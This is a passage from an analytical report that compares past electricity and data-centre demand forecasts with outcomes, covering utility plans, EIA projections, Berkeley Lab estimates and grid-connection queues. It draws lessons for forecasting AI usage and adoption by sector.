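| Puget Sound Energy | 1.7% | −0.2% | +1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| NorthWestern | 0.6% | 1.2% | −2% | none | 4.1% |

Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated energy growth, and eight of the 11 that forecast peak demand overestimated its growth. PacifiCorp is a borderline case because, measured from 2006, its plan underestimated energy growth, with a forecast of 1.1% a year against actual growth of 1.5%.

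A small cumulative error can hide a large error at the end of the period. The New Mexico utility's forecast was only 7% too high over the whole period, but it grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than actual use. If the gap widened steadily, the forecast started about 6% too low and was about 20% too high by 2014. Many AI forecasts are for a single year, so the error in the final year is more relevant to them.

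Adding the utilities' forecasts together cancels almost none of the error. The errors total 176 terawatt-hours if their signs are ignored, and 173 terawatt-hours, or 7.5% of what customers used, if overestimates and underestimates offset each other. The correlation formula gives this result when nearly all errors share a cause.

One shared cause was the recession that began in 2008. Carvallo and colleagues treat it as a stress test, since a 20-year forecast is almost certain to run into some recession. If bad timing had been the whole explanation, plans written after the recession started should have been much better. The growth rates that Avista forecast in successive plans suggest otherwise:

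| First year of forecast | Forecast energy growth to 2014 | Actual growth to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.4% | −0.1% |
| 2007 | 2.6% | −0.4% |
| 2009 | 1.8% | −0.4% |
| 2011 | 1.6% | −1.1% |

Avista's 2009 plan assumed that the recession would end by 2011. The company did not report that jobs and population in its area had begun to recover until its 2015 plan. At Portland General Electric, Puget Sound Energy, Seattle City Light and New Mexico's utility, the gap between forecast and actual growth rates was wider in later plans than in earlier ones. These later comparisons cover as little as two years, so weather or one large customer could account for much of the gap. Errors in the later forecasts also had less time to build up. The New Mexico utility's 2007 forecast grew about 29% more than actual use over seven years, and its 2012 forecast grew about 14% more over two.

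About three-quarters of the utilities used economic and population forecasts from other organisations, and by the later plans seven of the 12 bought them from one company, IHS Global Insight. One planner told the researchers anonymously that one vendor's county forecasts had "consistently over-stated the speed and strength of the economic recovery". The planner suspected that utilities chose the vendor partly because state governments did, which made the figures easier to defend to regulators. AI forecasts could likewise share the same errors if forecasters all rely on the same few estimates of chip shipments, adoption and efficiency gains.

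Errors were larger at utilities that sold more of their power to industry. Factories' power use depends heavily on the economy, and one closure can remove a large load at once. Companies also often tell their utility when they plan to arrive or expand, but rarely when they plan to close or shrink. A forecaster who relies on these announcements will therefore hear more about growth than about decline. Surveys of companies' AI plans may have the same bias if firms announce new projects more readily than cancelled ones.

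The most complex models did slightly better. The three utilities whose models the researchers rated most complex had an average cumulative error of 4%, counting overestimates and underestimates alike, compared with 10% for the five with models of medium complexity and 7% for the three with the simplest. But the most complex models' growth-rate forecasts missed by 1.6 percentage points a year, about the same as the medium group's 1.4. With so few utilities in each group, chance could explain the differences. Hybrid models did not do much better than other methods. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), the journal article from the same research, describes the link between complexity and accuracy as mild and names overestimated economic growth as a key reason for the errors.

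The utilities' uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. Nine utilities published low and high cases for energy as well as a central forecast, and at seven of them actual growth was below the low case. Colorado's cases ranged from 1.6% to 2.0% growth a year, but actual use fell by 0.4% a year. Planners had often created the low and high cases by shifting the central forecast up or down, so the cases were all based on the assumption that the economy would keep growing. The UK government's narrow range for AI demand in 2035 may have the same weakness.

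### Plants that followed the plan instead of the load

The 12 utilities forecast that their combined peak demand would rise by about 9 gigawatts by 2014. They planned about 12 gigawatts of new capacity and acquired about 11. Between 2007 and 2014 they added more than 8 gigawatts, while their combined peak rose by less than 1. Retirements of old plants, about 2.5 gigawatts, explain roughly a third of the excess. These capacity figures count only what a plant can be expected to provide at the peak, which for wind is a small part of its maximum.

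Carvallo and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts may matter less for building decisions than planners generally believe. Their evidence also supports nearly the opposite conclusion, because the utilities built about as much as their original forecasts called for and kept building after demand stalled. An accurate forecast at the start might have kept them from building several gigawatts of capacity. Accuracy would matter little only if the utilities would have built the same plants anyway, for example to meet renewable-energy rules or to guard against a sudden rebound in demand. The researchers mention both possibilities but did not test them.

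The utilities could have responded sooner. Several had calculated that they would need 20–40% more or less capacity if demand differed from the central forecast. But few plans included a response to this, and purchases mostly followed the central case. One exception was PacifiCorp, which Utah's regulator required to publish "resource acquisition paths" setting out in advance how it would respond to particular outcomes.

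### Audits of US government forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, publishes long-range national projections. Earlier audits suggested that adding up sectors worked well. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, examined the EIA's five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998. The average error was only 0.1% for total energy use, but forecasts averaged 5.9% too high for industry and 4.5% too low for transport. They found no sign that forecasts for individual sectors improved over two decades.

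These figures measure bias, so individual forecasts could have missed by more. The errors would also cancel only as long as the industry and transport forecasts kept missing in opposite directions. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, which divides energy use into 14 combinations of fuel and sector, found that errors often ran in the same direction for years and that forecasts of residential electricity use were significantly biased.

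The cancellation did not last. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares projections published since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021:

| Energy use | Average absolute error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 7.0% | 67% |
| Commercial buildings | 7.2% | 57% |
| Industry | 11.2% | 83% |
| Transport | 11.6% | 79% |
| Total | 9.2% | 81% |

The four sector errors average 9.3%, almost the same as the error for the total. The comparison is rough because the total includes energy lost in power stations. But the sector errors clearly cancelled little, because projections for every sector were usually too high. In the earlier audit, the industry and transport projections had missed in opposite directions.

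Errors in forecasts for different fuels cancel more dependably in power generation. EIA's projections of coal generation since 2007 were wrong by 49% on average, and 98% of them were too high. Its projections for natural gas were wrong by 20%, and 92% were too low. Yet projections of total electricity sales, over a longer period, were wrong by only 7.4%. Coal and gas compete to supply the same demand, so when coal plants generate less than expected, gas plants often generate more. Industries that use AI do not usually substitute for one another in this way. During a chip shortage, however, capacity fixes total use, so a token that one sector uses is unavailable to the others. Errors in forecasts of each sector's use would then tend to cancel, but errors in forecasts of demand would not.

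### Periods when forecasts were too low

Electricity forecasts have not always been too high. The table shows how far the forecasts in several editions of EIA's outlook were from actual electricity sales.

| Edition | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | −9.0% | −9.9% | −7.6% | | |
| 1996 | −8.3% | −8.1% | −4.0% | +4.4% | |
| 1999 | −2.6% | −2.1% | +2.3% | +10.4% | +16.9% |
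| 2002 | | +3.6% | +11.1% | +22.3% | +32.2% |
| 2008 | | | +3.0% | +9.0% | +14.6% |
| 2015 | | | | +0.7% | +6.0% |

The 1994 edition projected sales growth of 1.3% a year to 2000, and actual growth was 2.6%. Forecasters then raised their projections just as growth was about to slow. The 2002 edition was 29% too high for 2019, before the pandemic reduced sales in 2020. The 1996 edition was too low for every year from 1995 to 2011 and too high from 2012 to 2015, so whether it appears too low or too high depends on the year checked.

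Part of the later bias arises because EIA's main projection assumes that current laws stay the same. New laws have generally reduced energy use, so the projection tends to be too high even when the model works as intended. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also attributes the bias to slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, and a shift towards activities that need less energy. A forecast of AI demand that holds token prices, model efficiency or regulation at today's level has a similar bias, though its direction depends on which of them changes.

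NERC's forecasts were also too low for a time. Hudson compared them with outcomes one year later and found that electricity supplied exceeded the forecast by 2.1% in 1987, 3.0% in 1988 and 1.7% in 1989. Peak demand exceeded its forecast by 5.8% in 1988. He attributes the growth mainly to a strong economy and extreme weather, and notes that utilities had reasons to prefer a low forecast. Regulators had begun refusing to let them charge customers for plants that turned out to be unnecessary, and a low sales forecast could justify a higher price per kilowatt-hour. In 1993 he judged that demand was more likely to exceed the forecasts than fall short of them, and he was right for the rest of the decade.

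A decade later, Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) again questioned how much confidence NERC's demand forecasts deserved. A reader took it to mean that NERC consistently underestimated growth, and objected in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that forecasts assume average temperatures, while actual peaks reflect the weather on the day. Peaks can exceed a reasonable forecast. In August 2020, for example, a heat wave pushed California's demand above planning targets and, together with other problems, led grid operators to order power cuts that affected nearly half a million people.

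The largest underestimates in EIA's review were for solar power, which was growing quickly from a small base. The 2007 edition projected 3.5 terawatt-hours of solar generation in 2021, but the actual figure was 163.7, about 47 times as much. Even the 2015 edition was too low by a factor of three. Costs fell quickly, and Congress repeatedly extended tax credits that EIA had assumed would expire. Missing data on small installations before 2014 explain some of the gap in the earlier editions. AI use has also grown quickly as costs fell, so in these respects it is more like solar power than total electricity sales.

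Electricity forecasts therefore have no constant bias that forecasters could correct for. They were too high in the 1970s, too low in the late 1980s and 1990s, and too high again after 2000. In each period, forecasters assumed recent growth would continue, and when the growth rate changed, they took years to adjust. AI forecasts made during rapid growth would be too high if growth slowed suddenly, but the electricity record doesn't show when that would happen.

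### What carries over to AI

The most useful lessons are about how forecasters behave, because forecasters in other industries could behave the same way. Utilities shared assumptions, used ranges that were too narrow, heard more about customers' plans to grow than to shrink, and kept expecting a return to earlier growth.

The size of these errors is a poor guide to errors in AI forecasts, because electricity demand grows slowly. The 12 utilities' forecasts of total energy use were off by less than 20%, mainly because most of the demand already existed when they wrote their plans. Their forecasts of growth were far worse. Portland General Electric, for example, expected 2.6% a year and got 0.2%. If AI use grew 2.5-fold a year for four years, 97% of the final amount would be growth, so nearly all of the error in the total would come from the growth forecast. If a forecast had token use tripling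 every year when it only doubled, it would be 50% too high after one year and more than seven times the actual amount after five.

Electricity use also changes more gradually than prices because, as EIA points out, appliances, cars and industrial machines are expensive and last for years. A company can move its AI work to a cheaper model within days, or connect a new agent that uses a hundred times as many tokens. AI forecasts can therefore rely less on demand changing slowly, whether up or down.

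Price also matters much more for AI inference than for electricity. About half of the utilities in the Berkeley Lab study reported price elasticities, which measure how strongly demand responds to price. All were between −0.1 and −0.2, and two other utilities found no significant response. With an elasticity of −0.15, a 65% fall in price raises use by only 17%. Goldman Sachs estimates that the cost of producing a token falls by about 65% each year, while token volumes have grown about 10-fold a year. If prices fell as fast as costs and nothing else had changed, that growth would require an elasticity of about −2.2. This is not a measurement, since models also improved and more people started using them. But a forecaster who used the electricity elasticities would have to attribute nearly all of the growth to those other causes.

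With an elasticity that high, errors in price forecasts lead to errors in demand forecasts. If a forecaster expects a price twice as high as the actual one, demand will be 11% above the forecast at an elasticity of −0.15, twice the forecast at −1, and more than four times the forecast at −2.2. The 1970s are a warning to forecasters who extend today's growth in token use. They are also assuming that prices will keep falling at today's rate, and demand could fall far short of the forecast if prices only levelled off.

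Hudson observed that a utility that built too much had only a temporary surplus when demand grew quickly, but might wait many years for customers to catch up when demand grew slowly. A 20% surplus lasts about nine years if demand grows 2% a year, but only about ten weeks if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Fast growth no longer offers this protection once it stops, which is also when large surpluses tend to appear.

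The two industries also differ in who pays for a forecasting mistake. A regulated utility normally recovers the cost of its plants from customers, who had no say in the forecast, unless regulators refuse to allow it. Companies that buy AI chips mostly risk their own investors' money, but the power plants and lines that serve them may last for decades, and other electricity customers can end up paying for those. The Bulletin's article recommends deposits and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a data-centre company pays for the power it reserved whether or not it uses it. The Washington utilities had signed similar contracts to pay for their share of the plants' capacity, but these failed to protect bondholders because a court found that many of the utilities had no authority to sign them. Even a valid contract offers little protection if the company runs out of money, which could happen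 if AI demand fell sharply.

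## How forecasts of data-centre electricity demand turned out

Data centres use a small part of the electricity that utilities plan for, but the growth rate of their demand has changed far more sharply than that of total demand. US data-centre demand nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005, almost stopped growing after 2010, and now rises by about a fifth a year. Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Their accuracy is hard to measure because no complete national inventory of US data centres and their electricity use exists, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and until recently many utilities did not track data centres as a separate kind of customer. The outcomes below are therefore also estimates, mostly from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), whose researchers revise past years as better equipment data arrive, so a 10% gap between forecast and outcome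 may not show that the forecast was wrong.

### The internet and the grid, 1999

In a May 1999 Forbes article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the dispute that followed.

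They multiplied the number of devices by the power each drew and the hours it was used. They wrote that a typical PC with its accessories needed 1,000 watts and that its owner spent 12 hours a week online. They put the result at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although those figures give only 624. Researchers from Berkeley Lab, the US Environmental Protection Agency and an industry association wrote to the magazine that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. Amory Lovins, who ran an energy-efficiency institute, objected that a group promoting coal had sponsored the work. Mills confirmed that the group had paid for part of it.

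At the EPA's request, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues went through the report behind the article line by line in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999). Jonathan Koomey, a Berkeley Lab scientist, had measured the power use of office equipment for years. The table shows the five largest categories, in TWh a year.

| Category | Mills | Koomey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
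| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 |
| All categories, including others | 295 | about 37 |

Mills had assumed that every mainframe drew 125 kilowatts, plus the same again for cooling. That was close to the consumption of Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world. He had also counted 4 million websites as 4 million servers, although one server can host dozens of sites. Koomey and colleagues called their own figures preliminary, and some were rough, such as the assumption of five sites per server. But each of their corrections to the five categories lowered the total, so Mills's errors had not offset one another.

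According to Berkeley Lab's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, by August 2000 Koomey had a fuller estimate, which put all office, telephone and network equipment, including the electricity used to make it, at about 3% of US electricity consumption, a quarter of what Mills claimed. In a Berkeley Lab paper published that year, Koomey wrote that the alleged explosive growth in demand "simply does not show up in the data".

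The forecast's worst error was its estimate of current use, which could have been checked with a power meter. It put computing at 13% of grid electricity, when the correct figure was 3%. Going from 13% to half of the grid in ten years takes growth of about 14% a year if total demand stays flat, and data centres' electricity use did grow that fast from 2000 to 2005. Starting from 3%, the same growth would have taken computing to about 12% of the grid.

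### The 2007 report to Congress and the plateau

According to the trade publication IT Jungle, the EPA reported to Congress in 2007 that data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006, twice as much as in 2000. The EPA projected that they would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if current trends continued, with little done to improve efficiency.

Berkeley Lab's later estimates imply that US data centres used about 68 TWh in 2011, so the EPA's projection was almost 50% too high. The EPA had projected growth of about 10% a year, and the actual rate was closer to 2%. The recession that began in 2008 probably explains some of the difference. But the EPA's figure was a warning about what would happen without better efficiency, and companies did become more efficient, so its error was smaller than it looks. A utility that had treated the warning as a forecast would still have planned for too much demand.

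In its next national study, published in June 2016, Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, about 1.8% of the country's electricity. Use had grown nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and only 4% from 2010 to 2014. The lab projected another 4% by 2020, to 73 TWh, although it expected 40% more servers than in 2010. It estimated efficiency savings from 2010 to 2020 at about 620 TWh, or an average of 62 TWh a year. Without those savings, data centres would have used nearly twice as much electricity.

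In *Surprise!*, a blog post about the study, Koomey attributes much of the saving to cloud companies' very large data centres, which keep their machines busy. Nearly all the growth in server shipments since 2010 had gone to these centres, and smaller ones would have needed more servers to do the same work. In 2020, Eric Masanet and co-authors reported a similar pattern worldwide. According to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, global data-centre electricity use was basically flat from 2010 to 2018 while demand for computing soared.

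The 2016 projection for 2020 was close. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent research organisation, estimates that data centres used about 2% of US electricity that year, or roughly 78 TWh. But growth was already picking up again, and a forecast that extended the plateau into the 2020s would have been far too low. At the 2010 to 2014 growth rate, US data centres would have used about 77 TWh in 2024, but they used about 192 TWh.

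### Counting servers

Berkeley Lab's researchers returned to the subject in December 2024. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. Their method, like that of the 2026 update, starts from equipment shipments. In simplified form:

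**Electricity per year = sum over equipment types of (units in use × average power × 8,760 hours) × PUE**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling and other overheads. The units in use are those that buyers received over the past several years, minus those they have retired. Average power depends on how busy a machine is and how much it draws when idle. Suppose a server draws 2 kilowatts when idle, and its power rises linearly with utilisation to its rated 10 kilowatts. At 20% utilisation, it averages 3.6 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues found in 1999 that one mistake was to assume that servers run at their rated power.

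Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated the figures in June 2026. They estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range their laboratory had published only 18 months earlier. The main reasons were that market researchers had cut their counts of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and that the team had lowered its estimates of the power that inference servers use. Errors in shipment data therefore affect even the most recent past. For 2028 they now expect 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range, and for 2030 they expect 649 TWh. They also changed some assumptions one at a time:

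| Change to the main case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | −11% |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 | +2% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| Inference servers draw more when idle and run busier | 782 | +21% |

The largest effect comes from inference. In the last case the researchers raised both the idle power and the utilisation of inference servers from 20% to 30%. By the straight-line rule, a 10-kilowatt server would then average 5.1 kilowatts instead of 3.6. Because the number of servers stays the same, data centres would need the same grid connections but much more electricity. A forecast could therefore be right about capacity in gigawatts but 20% wrong about electricity use in terawatt-hours.

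The low end of the published range, 521 TWh, combines all the assumptions that reduce demand, and the high end, 843 TWh, combines all those that increase it. Smith and colleagues consider it unlikely that every assumption would go to its extreme at once and present the range as a stress test. They chose not to model a shortage of grid power, a technical breakthrough or a market collapse.

A forecast of data centres' share of electricity use also depends on a forecast of total use. Smith and colleagues put data centres at 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, using a total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (the successor to the council that published the NERC forecasts). That total implies that all other electricity use will grow by 24% in six years. If other use did not grow, the 649 TWh they forecast for data centres would be about 14% of the total.

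### Use in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) found no evidence of explosive growth in national electricity demand. The chip maker Nvidia funded the paper, and the data ended in 2023, when US electricity use fell. The paper also compared actual generation since 2009 with forecasts from utilities and grid operators that supply about three-quarters of US power, and found that the forecasts had usually been too high. In 2023 the same organisations forecast growth of 26% by 2033, or about 2.4% a year, far faster than they had forecast before.

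The 2023 forecasts have been right so far. US electricity demand grew by 2.8% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, an average of 2.4%, according to the International Energy Agency's review *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The agency's figures cover the whole country, and a cold winter raised demand in 2025, so the close match is partly luck. But a planner who had lowered the forecasts because of the forecasters' record would have been too low in both years.

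The agency attributes around half of the 2025 increase to data centres. If total demand was about 4,100 TWh in 2024, half of a 2% rise is about 41 TWh, which would bring data-centre demand to roughly 233 TWh, up 21%. Growth of between 12% and 36% a year from that level would put 2028 demand within Berkeley Lab's original range. Reaching the central figure of 464 TWh would require growth of about 26% a year, slightly faster than the 2025 rate.

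EPRI's 2024 forecast put data centres at between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity use in 2030, or roughly 200 to 400 TWh based on the World Resources Institute's figures. By the estimate above, US data centres had already passed the bottom of that range in 2025. EPRI has since raised its forecast. The table compares four forecasts of US data-centre electricity use in 2030.

| Forecaster | Year published | Forecast for 2030 (TWh) |
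|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 2024 | about 200–400 |
| International Energy Agency | 2025 | about 430 |
| EPRI | 2026 | about 390–800 |
| Berkeley Lab | 2026 | 649 (521–843) |

The bottom of EPRI's new range is about where the top of the old one was. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* puts EPRI's increase at 55–65%, perhaps because the analysts compared individual scenarios instead of the ends of the range. Rhodium, a research firm, forecast in September 2025 that data centres would use 10% of US generation in 2030, and later modelled a case with 14%. Rhodium also notes that recent estimates tend to be higher than older ones. If forecasters used all the available information, they would revise up about as often as down. A run of upward revisions suggests that they are adjusting too slowly, as NERC's forecasters did when revising down in the 1970s and 1980s.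 The current figures may therefore still be low, although growth could end before 2030 and make them all too high.

Global forecasts have moved less. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 3% of the world's electricity by 2030. The agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that their use grew 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projection, and forecasts a rise from 485 TWh that year to 950 TWh in 2030. By November the 2030 forecast was roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

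One good year is weak support for a five-year forecast, especially as the agency expects growth to slow. Electricity use at data centres built for AI rose 50% in 2025. The agency forecasts that it will triple by 2030, which implies growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. It considers faster growth unlikely in the next few years because of shortages of chips, memory and grid equipment, but thinks demand could exceed its forecast after 2030, once investment has relieved them.

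The world and US forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If the world's data centres use 950 TWh in 2030, as the agency forecasts, and US ones use 649 TWh, as Berkeley Lab forecasts, the rest of the world will use 301 TWh, only 35% more than in 2024. Either Berkeley Lab's figure is too high, the agency's is too low, or nearly all of the world's new data centres will be in the United States. Smith and colleagues say the agency's 2025 method was broadly the same as theirs, and attribute the gap between the two US forecasts, 430 and 649 TWh, to different assumptions about future chip shipments.

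### Speculative load

National researchers can count chips, but a utility has to know whether a particular data centre will open in its area. Its main evidence is the queue of companies that have asked for a grid connection. Many of these requests are for speculative load, meaning projects that may never go ahead or that developers have also proposed elsewhere. Applying costs little, so a developer who wants power quickly can apply to several utilities and withdraw the other applications once one answers. If three utilities each add the same 500-megawatt project to their forecasts, the national total includes 1,500 megawatts for a site that will need 500 at most. Koomey, Schmidt and Das point out that only national or regional tracking of projects could remove the duplicates, and that no public system does this.

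In 2025 AEP Ohio, a utility in one of the busier data-centre states, imposed additional requirements on data centres that wanted a connection. Its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to the Bulletin's article. A planner who had relied on the original queue would have prepared for more than twice the load that applicants would commit to under the new requirements.

Some of the 17 gigawatts that dropped out may have been real projects that developers moved to a utility with easier terms, in which case Ohio's forecast improved and the national one did not change. The remaining 13 gigawatts may not all open, because developers can still lose their financing or run into construction problems.

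A utility can also discount its queue without changing the rules. Some now assign each project a probability according to its stage of development:

**Expected load = sum over projects of (requested capacity × probability of opening × share of capacity used)**

Suppose data centres have asked a utility for 10,000 megawatts. Projects under construction make up 1,000 of that and have a 90% chance of opening, projects with signed contracts make up 2,000 and have a 50% chance, and early inquiries make up 7,000 and have a 10% chance. The expected capacity is 900 + 1,000 + 700, or 2,600 megawatts. If, at the busiest hour, data centres draw 60% of the capacity they requested, the utility should plan for about 1,560 megawatts, less than a sixth of the total requested.

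According to the World Resources Institute, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, discounts its forecast based on how late earlier projects started, how gradually their demand rose, and what share of the data-centre load that utilities had expected is actually operating. But past completion rates come from years of easy financing. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers would cancel many projects at once, and those rates would be too high. Even without such a loss of confidence, a utility with two or three giant projects cannot rely on averages, because each project either opens or doesn't.

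### Requests compared with construction

The Ohio queue looks even stranger when compared with national figures. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators keep backup capacity and take equipment down for maintenance. At that rate, the 192 TWh used in 2024 corresponds to about 44 gigawatts of connections nationwide. AEP Ohio's queue at its peak was two-thirds of that. The increase in 2025, about 41 TWh by the estimate above, would need a little over 9 gigawatts of new connections nationwide, less than a third of what developers had requested from this one utility.

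Epoch AI's chip sales data imply 14.6 gigawatts of new demand worldwide in 2025. The US share, 72%, is 10.5 gigawatts. This estimate and the previous one are both around 10 gigawatts a year, though they measure slightly different things because chips take months to install and some replace older ones. Even in Berkeley Lab's main case, the US would need about 17.4 gigawatts of new connections a year until 2030, almost exactly the amount that left AEP Ohio's queue.

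Utilities' published forecasts have risen much faster than construction. The consulting firm Grid Strategies added up the growth in summer peak demand that US utilities expected over the next five years, and the World Resources Institute reports that the total rose from 38 gigawatts in the 2023 forecasts to 128 gigawatts in the 2024 forecasts. The 2024 total implies growth of about 26 gigawatts a year from all kinds of customers, but average US demand rose by only about 9 gigawatts in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable because summer peaks are well above the average, but for the forecast to be on course, the peak would have to be rising almost three times as fast as the average.

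The International Energy Agency, which tracks building sites by satellite, found that the capacity of data centres designed for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. But it also found that only about a fifth of the planned US data-centre projects with their own gas-fired power had begun clearing land or building. Data centres that do open often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers over time, so a developer's honest request for a connection can still overstate demand for several years.

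Rhodium attributes part of the spread among national forecasts to this difference in evidence, and says that counting connection requests overestimates demand compared with counting hardware shipments. Each chip has one buyer and one location, so it can't be counted in several states. Shipment data can also be biased, though. Smith and colleagues had to assume that all custom AI chips went to US data centres because market researchers supply only a global figure, but Google, for one, also runs its chips in Asia and Europe. Forecasts of chip supply can also be too low, as London Economics International's was.

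### Efficiency and the length of the forecast

Several of these mistakes come from extending recent growth in electricity use without considering how much efficiency gains were holding it down. If US data centres' electricity use had kept growing at its 2000 to 2005 rate, it would have reached about 172 TWh in 2014, two and a half times the actual figure. A forecast that extended the later plateau to 2024 would have been 60% too low.

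A better approach is to forecast computing and efficiency separately. Koomey, Schmidt and Das report that since 2000 the computing done per unit of electricity, at peak output, has doubled about every 2.6 years, or 31% a year. At that rate, electricity use rises only if computing grows by more than 31% a year. Cloud companies saved more electricity in the 2010s by moving work from underused servers to busier ones, but each workload can be moved this way only once. Even after gains in chip efficiency, the power that new AI chips need has been growing by about 85% a year, so gains as fast as those of the 2010s no longer offset growth.

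Savings per request are an even poorer guide to total demand. The International Energy Agency estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI data centres rose by half in 2025 because people used the models far more, and for more energy-intensive tasks such as video generation and agents. The agency calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. A 2024 forecast based only on chat would therefore have shown AI having little effect on the grid.

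Shipment data help most over the next two years, because market researchers know what buyers have already ordered. Smith and colleagues put the horizon for such orders at six months to two years. Beyond that, the shipment figures are themselves forecasts of AI demand. Between successive releases, the firm whose data Berkeley Lab uses cut its forecast of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half. Part of the cut came from a change in the unit of counting. The firm also raised its revenue forecast because each chip had become larger and more expensive, so the implied power use did not fall in proportion. Even so, the 15% change in chip numbers that Berkeley Lab's researchers tested is much smaller than the revisions they had already seen. Their estimate for 2027 rests largely on orders, while their estimate of 649 TWh for 2030 depends on how much AI people will want to use by then.

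## What usage data show about AI demand by sector

Usage data can test two inputs to a sector model, adoption and intensity (the amount each adopter uses). Government statisticians measure adoption regularly, but evidence on intensity comes mostly from AI companies' own records and from reports about a few heavy users. Intensity varies far more between kinds of work than adoption does.

### Adoption by industry

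Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It draws them from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% had used AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. In early May, when the national rate was 19.8%, 39.7% of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, along with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

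The wording of the question has a large effect on the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the rate that September was 10%, according to the US think tank EIG. When the Bureau asked about any business function, the rate was 17.3%. The new wording increased the rate 1.7-fold, more than growth did over the following year. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and the national rate barely moved. The health care rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had risen by almost as much two weeks earlier, so the drop may be sampling noise.

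The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. The rate was 58% in the information and communication sector and 13% in construction. IADS's *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors* gives ONS figures of 50.7% for education and 15.7% for wholesale and retail. The ONS counts a firm as using AI if it uses any of several technologies, including older kinds of machine learning. Only 18% of firms used large language models, so a forecaster who multiplied the 35% by tokens per firm would count almost twice as many language-model users as there are.

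Other sources give much higher rates. Ramp, a company that processes corporate spending, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's definition with those of the Census Bureau and McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of senior executives instead.

| Sample | What counts as adoption | Rate |
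|---|---|---|
| US employers, Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| UK firms with 10 or more staff, ONS, June 2026 | Uses at least one AI technology | 35% |
| Over 85,000 US businesses, Ramp, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
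| 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Firm size explains part of the spread. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while the Census Bureau gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. A forecaster could use any of these rates in a sector model, provided they multiply it by the average use of the same group. Ramp's data count a firm that pays for one subscription as an adopter, so multiplying Ramp's 56% by the tokens a software company uses per employee would give far too high a total.

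The sources also rank industries differently. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's data, puts retail ahead of health care. In the Census Bureau's survey, health care is above the national average and retail is well below it. Ramp's data leave out free tools and AI features built into other software, and many clinics may use AI in those ways.

### What AI companies' records measure

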